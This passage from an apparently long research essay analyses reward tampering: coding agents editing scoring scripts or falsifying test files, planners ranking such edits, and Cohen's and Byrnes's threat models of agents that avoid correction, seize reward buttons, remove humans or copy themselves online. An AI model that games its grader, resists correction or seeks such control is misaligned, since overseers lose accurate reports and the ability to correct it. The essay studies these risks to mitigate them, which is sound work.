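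A model that had never read about hacks might be more likely to copy those that resemble normal testing files, because it would have less reason to suspect a file that looks like part of the project. When the program contained an obvious trick, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 19 per cent of its submissions. It copied hacks much more often when they resembled normal testing files.

How much filtering harms a coding agent's ordinary work depends on what developers remove. Removing articles about cheating on tests would do little harm, but the agent could still predict what an edit does. It might mainly become less likely to think of the edit. Removing test scripts and manuals as well would weaken those predictions, but make the agent worse at repairing tests, which programmers often ask it to do. An agent that reviews other agents' code also needs to recognise tampering. Nobody appears to have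 measured these losses.

A better compromise might be for developers to filter out only descriptions of their own graders, such as where the scoring code is and which copy is used to compute the reward. A coding agent doesn't need this information to work on a user's project. The agent could still read any script it has access to, but it might not know whether editing that script would affect its reward.

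### Shallow beliefs and ideas brought to mind

Jose and Stastny's main finding is that a model can act on an implanted belief in many tests even though the belief has not replaced what it learned in pretraining. After reading documents that said reward hacking was acceptable, their model defended this view under questioning and judged its own hacks more favourably. They hoped it could then learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways, but it became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents. Stating in the prompt that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment when the model had not read the documents.

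The same method did work for adding a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of the model on documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. When this copy learned to hack, it also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. They conclude that documents can add an association more easily than remove one formed in pretraining, at least in this one model and with this amount of training.

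This objection is weaker against experiments that add knowledge of graders than against attempts to reassure a model about them. A document explaining how a scoring script works mostly adds new information. Hu and colleagues' models later used such information, so they had learned it deeply enough for it to affect their behaviour. The objection is stronger against the contrastive experiment, because a model might act on a new belief about its grader in short tests but return to its older view after more training.

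Training on documents about a subject also makes a model think of that subject more often, whether or not it learns anything new. Højmark and colleagues deliberately increased this effect so that the models would use the new facts while coding. Comparing models taught opposite beliefs partly removes this problem, since both sets of documents discuss the grader equally often. The studies that taught models how to hack had no such comparison, so their models may have hacked because they knew what would work or because they had read tens of thousands of documents about hacking.

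The two-world method could separate these explanations. In both worlds, the documents would describe agents' scoring scripts and how someone could edit them. In the first world, developers use the script inside the container, while in the second they run a clean copy that the agent cannot reach. Both sets would make tampering equally easy to think of, but only the first would imply that it raises the agent's score. If the calendar agent edited its script much more often in the first world, the cause would be its knowledge of which script developers use.

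### From these models to planning agents

None of these models plans with a separate world model, so these experiments, like the studies of o3 and Mythos 5, apply most directly to agents that plan in their own written reasoning. In those agents, extra training can change the proposals and the predictions at once.

If an agent has a world model and a separate planner that proposes actions, training only the world model on documents about the scoring script would improve its predictions about the script but would not directly make the planner more likely to propose editing it. Training only the planner on those documents could produce many tampering rollouts whose results the world model cannot predict. An experimenter could train either part, both or neither, then count the rollouts that include the edit and record their scores. This would measure the effect of knowledge on the search separately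 from its effect on the agent's final choice.

Another difference could make knowledge of the grader more dangerous in a planner than in a language model. A language model apparently has to learn to act on what it knows about reward, since the documents had little effect on hacking before reinforcement learning, and beliefs about the grader influenced the late o3 checkpoint much more than the early one. A planner that picks the rollout with the highest predicted reward acts on this knowledge by design, which corresponds to a very large $w$ in the formula above. Once it proposes the edit, it needs no further training to choose it, provided that its reward predictor gives the edited script a high score.

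## Whether the planner would prefer the tampering plan

After a planner simulates editing its scoring script, it still has to compare that rollout with the ones that don't involve tampering. The same tampering rollout can score 0.97 or 0, depending on what scores it.

### Four ways to score the same rollouts

Suppose the calendar agent has simulated its three plans and the world model's predictions are correct. Only the repair can make the calendar work. An *evaluator* scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner could use any of four evaluators.

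The simplest way to score the plans is by the reward signal the agent expects to receive. After the edit, the edited script produces that signal, so the three plans keep their earlier invented scores of 0.58, 0.89 and 0.97.

A planner could instead apply the current reward function to the predicted outcome, here by running an unedited copy of the script on the predicted container. The broken calendar fails the tests, so the edit scores 0. The stored answers still pass and now rank first. The reward model in *SWE-World* is close to this design because it receives the official tests even if the agent has changed its own copies.

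MuZero and Dreamer 4 each use a learned reward predictor. Records of ordinary runs rarely contain a broken calendar with a printed 1, so they don't determine what reward such a predictor gives in that case. If it predicts $q$, the edit scores $0.97q$, which beats the repair when $q$ is above about 0.6.

Finally, a language model can read a description of the outcome and judge it, as GPT-4o did in WebDreamer. Its judgement depends on the description and the question. If the description mentions that the agent rewrote the script and left the leap-year rule unchanged, a competent judge will say the bug is not fixed. If the description contains only the last line of terminal output, the judge will probably give the edit the highest score. It would also give the highest score if asked how much reward the agent will get, because it would then be predicting the reward signal.

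In the table, the fully informed judge gives the stored answers 0.1 out of 1:

| Evaluator | Fix the bug | Store the answers | Edit the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward signal | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Today's script, applied to the outcome | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Learned predictor that relies on the verdict | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Learned predictor that relies on the calendar | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
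| Language model that reads only the printed result | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Language model that reads everything the agent did | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0 |

A language-model judge has the advantage that editing the script doesn't change it. But the world model writes the description, and an agent can influence it, for example by claiming in a code comment that the rule is fixed. The Qwen team's simulator raised its own marks with reassuring phrases of this kind.

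### When tampering is an instrumental goal

Everitt and colleagues use cause and effect to analyse the difference between the reward signal and today's reward function. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. They draw each design as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows lead from the agent's actions, through the things those actions affect, to its rewards. The agent can have a reason to change something to increase its reward only if that thing lies on a path from an action to a reward, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

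Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time, such as the text of the scoring script. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent choosing an action at time $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last step. Its action can change the later settings, and these affect the reward, so there is a path through the script. The alternative is to maximise

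$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

which scores every future state with the settings in force now. The agent can't change $\Theta_k$, because $\Theta_k$ was fixed before it acted. The path is gone, and with it the incentive to improve the score by rewriting the script. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

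The agent may still have a reason to protect its reward function. In one version of the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first. If the agent visits a user, the function changes to reward diamonds, as intended. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that uses its current function, and foresees that a corrected one would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as tampering too.

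The remedy is for the agent to plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions, even though it won't. This agent gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents.

These results depend on assumptions that can easily fail when the reward function is a script in a container. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the calendar's script also deletes the agent's unfinished work whenever a test fails. Disabling the deletion would help the agent finish the repair, which an unedited copy of the script would reward. The agent would then have a reason to edit the script even though its goal is not to get a false score.

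### Correct function, false inputs

An intact reward function can still receive false information. In another grid world, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile. The most rewarding plan is to fill the view with fakes and then go to the goal area. Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the agent changes only the function's input.

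The calendar agent could do the same by changing the expected weekdays in the test files to match what the broken program prints. An unedited copy of the script would then output 1 when it read those files. If this plan also took two actions and worked 99 per cent of the time, it would score 0.97, the same as editing the script did under the predicted signal. Keeping clean copies of the tests as well would block this plan, but the script would still depend on an accurate report of what the calendar program printed.

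Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to tamper is weaker when the agent and the reward function share the same observations, since an agent that covers the camera can't see what it is doing. This doesn't help when a scoring script reads its own files, because the agent can falsify them and still see the container.

### Scoring what the model believes

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a thought experiment in which an agent can put a "delusion box" between itself and the world to control what it observes. They argued that a reinforcement learning agent would use the box to show itself the maximum reward. In response, Hibbard (2012) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent's beliefs about the world be scored instead of its observations.

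Hibbard's agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes the utility of that history from the hidden states $z$ that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

In his first example, the environment consists of three on-off variables that run through a regular cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step. The agent normally observes two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite its observations, but this earns nothing because its utility doesn't depend on them. Overwriting them would also make it lose track of the cycle, since the chance that no slip has happened is only about 61 per cent after 50 steps. The agent therefore doesn't overwrite its observations. If slips never happened, an agent that had already learned the cycle would not have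 this reason to keep observing.

Hibbard shows this with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The proposal also requires a designer to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and that description must later match something in the model. Pretraining could help, since a model trained on software probably already represents what it means for a calendar to be correct. But the description might match the wrong thing, such as "the tests pass", and the agent would then value a passing test result.

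*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a related objection, showing that a utility function based on states does not guarantee that an agent will avoid tampering, because the state can include the delusion. If utility is defined as the reward the agent sees through the delusion box, the best state is one in which the box shows the maximum reward. This holds even if the world model is entirely accurate and represents the reward as fake. The planner's preference therefore depends more on what the utility function refers to than on whether the agent is deceived.

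### Testing the idea in learning agents

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a working algorithm. It protects the agent's learning. Whenever the agent receives a reward that differs enough from what it predicted, it makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains for a while on the old data plus the new experience, the other on the old data alone. The agent's present reward predictor and value function then score the behaviour of both copies, and the agent keeps the experience only if

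$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{with}}) \ge \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{without}})$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is the estimated total reward and $\pi$ is the behaviour each copy has learned. If these estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the intended reward, accepting an experience can make the forecast behaviour worse by at most $2\varepsilon$.

The experiments used four grid worlds and three simulated robots. In one grid world, a switch makes rocks appear to be worth 10 points each. A robot arm meant to reach for a target can earn 50 extra points by holding still in a small hidden region for 15 frames. The ordinary agents learned such tricks, while the protected agents did about as well on the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

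The method needs initial training on data without any hacking. Without this training, the protected agent in one grid world hacked just like the ordinary one, but 300 training steps were enough to prevent hacking in every run. Freezing the reward predictor after the initial training worked as well as using the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the frozen predictor was wrong.

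The protection also depended on forecasting. It was unreliable when the agent compared its behaviour before and after a single learning step. By the time the behaviour changed, the reward predictor and value function had already learned to favour the hack, so they rated the new behaviour highly.

In the tomato-watering world, stepping on a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Opryshko and colleagues' method worked there only when they gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes. A planner that scores outcomes with today's reward function also needs a world model that tracks them. If the simulated world contains only what the camera shows, the reward function will give the same score to a watered tomato and a picture of one.

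### Cohen's argument, premise by premise

All of these designs are meant to keep the agent's goal tied to the task. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from reward will tend to end up with a goal other than the task. Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

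Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has observed. According to the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box. According to the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. The argument then runs:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, which includes gathering information that is worth the cost.
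3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If the agent has enough different actions available, some course of action probably exists that would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The first four premises imply that the agent would run an experiment, such as holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. The agent would then have a reason to control what the camera records. If it did only that, people would notice and switch it off, so an agent that plans far ahead would also try to stop them. The last two premises imply that it would probably succeed.

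For the calendar agent, the distal hypothesis is that reward comes from a working calendar, and the proximal one is that it comes from the script's output. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability $p$ and expects $N$ similar tasks. It could try the edit on the first task and keep editing if that brought a reward. Using the earlier scores, the expected gain over repairing every program is

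$$0.39\,pN - 0.58\,(1-p)$$

The 0.39 is the advantage of an edit over a repair, and the 0.58 is what the agent loses if the edit earns nothing. With one task, the experiment is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 60 per cent. With ten tasks the threshold is 13 per cent, and with a thousand it is 0.15 per cent, so an agent with a long future can find it worthwhile to test a hypothesis it considers very unlikely. These thresholds leave out discounting between tasks and any penalty for getting caught.

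Cohen accepts that each premise can fail. An agent that optimizes only its next few rewards would lose too much reward by running the experiment. He designed a pessimistic agent that avoids novel actions because it assumes the worst of several plausible models is true. A chess program could explain its reward as coming from winning at chess or from a computer on Earth that checks for checkmate. The first explanation is much simpler, so the program would never consider testing the second.

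Designers could try to refute the proximal model in advance by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button that marks the resulting reward as invalid. But the agent could adjust the model so that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This makes the proximal model slightly more complicated but doesn't rule it out.

### How pretraining changes the odds

The chess example suggests why pretraining matters to this argument. In the formal theory that Hibbard also uses, a hypothesis that takes more bits to describe starts out less probable, and each extra bit halves its probability. If the proximal hypothesis needs $d$ more bits than the distal one, the odds in its favour begin at

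$$\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})} = 2^{-d}$$

An agent that has only seen chessboards would have to describe computers, programs and memory from scratch, which could take thousands of bits. A pretrained model already represents all of these, so it needs only enough bits to point to the right one. With a thousand tasks ahead, the calendar agent's experiment is worth running if $d$ is at most nine.

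Cohen makes the same point about any agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras. He told Hear This Idea that an agent that already models them needs little extra to represent the idea that reward depends on the camera. He also expects developers to build advanced agents around pretrained world models.

Pretraining may even make the experiment unnecessary. A model trained on text about scoring scripts can predict that the reward will follow the edited script, provided it has identified the right script. The agent could then edit the script without first doing a trial run that might have alerted someone.

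But pretraining also gives the model reasons not to make the edit. The real grader may be a clean copy that the agent can't reach, or reviewers may notice the trial. Pretraining also lets the model describe the distal hypothesis more briefly, since people write at length about wanting software that works. The net effect on the odds depends on the corpus and the container, and nobody appears to have measured it.

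### Byrnes's account of learned values

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes that such an agent would normally try to maximise its reward signal. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent that learns a world model, a reward predictor and a *value function*, which estimates the rewards still to come. The agent can't use the real reward function to evaluate hypothetical actions, and learns about it only by receiving rewards. It chooses plans according to its learned values, and a separate, simple process adjusts those values whenever a reward differs from the prediction.

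In a simplified form, the adjustment is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the value the agent gives to an outcome, $r$ is the reward that actually arrives, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the calendar agent reads about scoring scripts, no unexpected reward arrives, so nothing changes its values. If it happens to edit the script and receives 1 where it predicted 0, the value of an edited script goes up. With a learning rate of 0.3, it would be 0.3 after one rewarded edit, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. From then on the edit would outscore the repair.

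Byrnes compares this to drug addiction, which people develop by taking drugs, not by learning that drugs exist. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard writes that he avoids methamphetamine because he can predict that it would stop him caring about his health and his family. On this view, a better world model can protect an agent's values by letting the agent foresee what tampering would do to them.

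An agent that receives rewards does not necessarily come to want reward itself. Byrnes discusses three influences on whether it will. First, credit for a reward tends to go to whatever came just before it, and the reward signal arrives too late to receive that credit. Second, the agent tends to keep an explanation it already has. Once it predicts its rewards accurately from working calendars, no error remains to make it value the script's output, even if it later learns that this output predicts reward equally well. Third, and in the other direction, the learning process may favour simple signals over abstract ideas, which would give a printed 1 an advantage over a correct leap-year rule.

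He also distinguishes a weak desire for reward, which competes with the agent's other desires, from a strong one that outweighs everything else. He expects weak desires to be more likely.

### The reward button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers what would happen if developers deliberately made an agent want its reward button pressed. The developers connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall and press it a few times while the agent watches. The press is easy to notice and comes immediately before the reward, so the agent learns to value it. A few presses should be enough, much as one good meal is enough to make a person plan to return to a restaurant. The developers should also turn off competing sources of reward, such as a reward for curiosity, and keep their promises about when they will press the button.

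They can then offer to press the button in return for work. Byrnes imagines giving the agent \$100,000 and promising to press the button if it turns this into \$1 billion and a year of checks finds nothing illegal or suspicious. The agent would work hard for this, provided it couldn't get the button pressed more easily another way.

Byrnes calls this a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button. It might force people to press it, drug them into wanting to, or build a robot to do it. It would probably want to get rid of most or all humans if it could, since they might interfere. His account therefore leads to the same danger as Cohen's once the agent has learned to value the button.

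Wanting someone to press the button differs from wanting reward. An agent that valued the press might object to someone cutting into the wall and connecting the wires directly, because this would replace the press. The calendar agent could similarly learn to value either a printed 1 or real tests that pass, and only valuing the printed 1 would give it a reason to edit the script.

A possible improvement is to hide the button by pausing the agent after it sends an email, scoring the email out of its sight, and letting it resume with the reward already in place. The agent would then associate the good feeling with sending the email. Byrnes still expects such an agent to seek power by getting a copy of itself onto the internet, so he doesn't consider this safe either.

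### Where the two accounts part

Cohen and Byrnes agree that an agent can understand how its reward is produced, and that an agent that has gained reward by tampering will probably want to do it again. They disagree about whether it would make the first edit. Cohen's agent looks for whatever produces reward, so learning that the script produces it already gives the agent a reason to try an edit. Byrnes's agent consults values learned from past rewards, and reading about the script doesn't change those values. They dispute whether the agent's predicted reward for an untried edit reflects what its world model knows about the source of reward, as well as the rewards it has already received.

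Cohen's main argument for this premise is about agents that must learn new goals quickly. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns points, and then pursue that. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. Cohen doubts that an agent could be far better than any person at collecting reward across many such settings without trying to collect it.

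This shows that a capable agent needs to learn what brings reward, but not that it must value an unfamiliar way of getting reward before it has first succeeded that way. Byrnes's agent would also learn a new game after a few rewards. It would learn more slowly when the first success is hard to find by accident, and Cohen's argument is strongest in those cases.

Human behaviour seems to support Byrnes, since most people know about drugs that would feel rewarding and don't take them. When the interviewers raised the similar point that people don't set out to maximise their number of descendants, Cohen answered that evolution is slow and responds only to what really happens. Human desires haven't adapted to sperm banks because they are too recent, whereas a computer with a world model can simulate a new situation and train the agent for it in advance.

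This means that an agent like Dreamer 4 could make its first few rewarded edits in imagination, where the reward comes from the reward predictor. If $q$, its prediction for a broken calendar with a printed 1, is near 0, even a thousand imagined edits won't teach the agent to prefer tampering. If $q$ is near 1, the agent can learn to prefer the edit without ever actually making it. Byrnes's comparison with drugs assumes a low $q$. That seems reasonable for a predictor trained from scratch on honest work, but less so for one built on a pretrained model that already represents a passing verdict the same way regardless of how it was produced.

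The evidence fits Byrnes's account in some conditions and Cohen's in others. In the experiments by Opryshko and colleagues, reward predictors frozen before the agent had found a hack usually continued to favour the intended task, as Byrnes would expect. These predictors were small networks trained only on the tasks, not on a general corpus. The documents that Højmark and colleagues used changed what o3 did, although they only described invented grader preferences that had never determined any reward. That is closer to what Cohen would expect. But the effect was much larger late in reinforcement learning than early on, so experience of being graded seems to have mattered as well.

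One explanation is that being rewarded by many graders teaches a model to value the approval of graders in general, and it then seeks a particular grader's approval once it learns about that grader. Byrnes's account allows for this, since a person who already wants money can learn from a description where to get more. A pretrained agent might then want to tamper with this script without ever having done so, because its experience with other graders had already given it the motive.

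The dispute applies only to agents that learn how to score their plans. If developers build a planner that uses a language model to predict which plan will receive the most reward, it judges plans by predicted reward, and the disputed premise is true by design. An accurate description of the scoring script is then enough for the planner to rank editing that script first.
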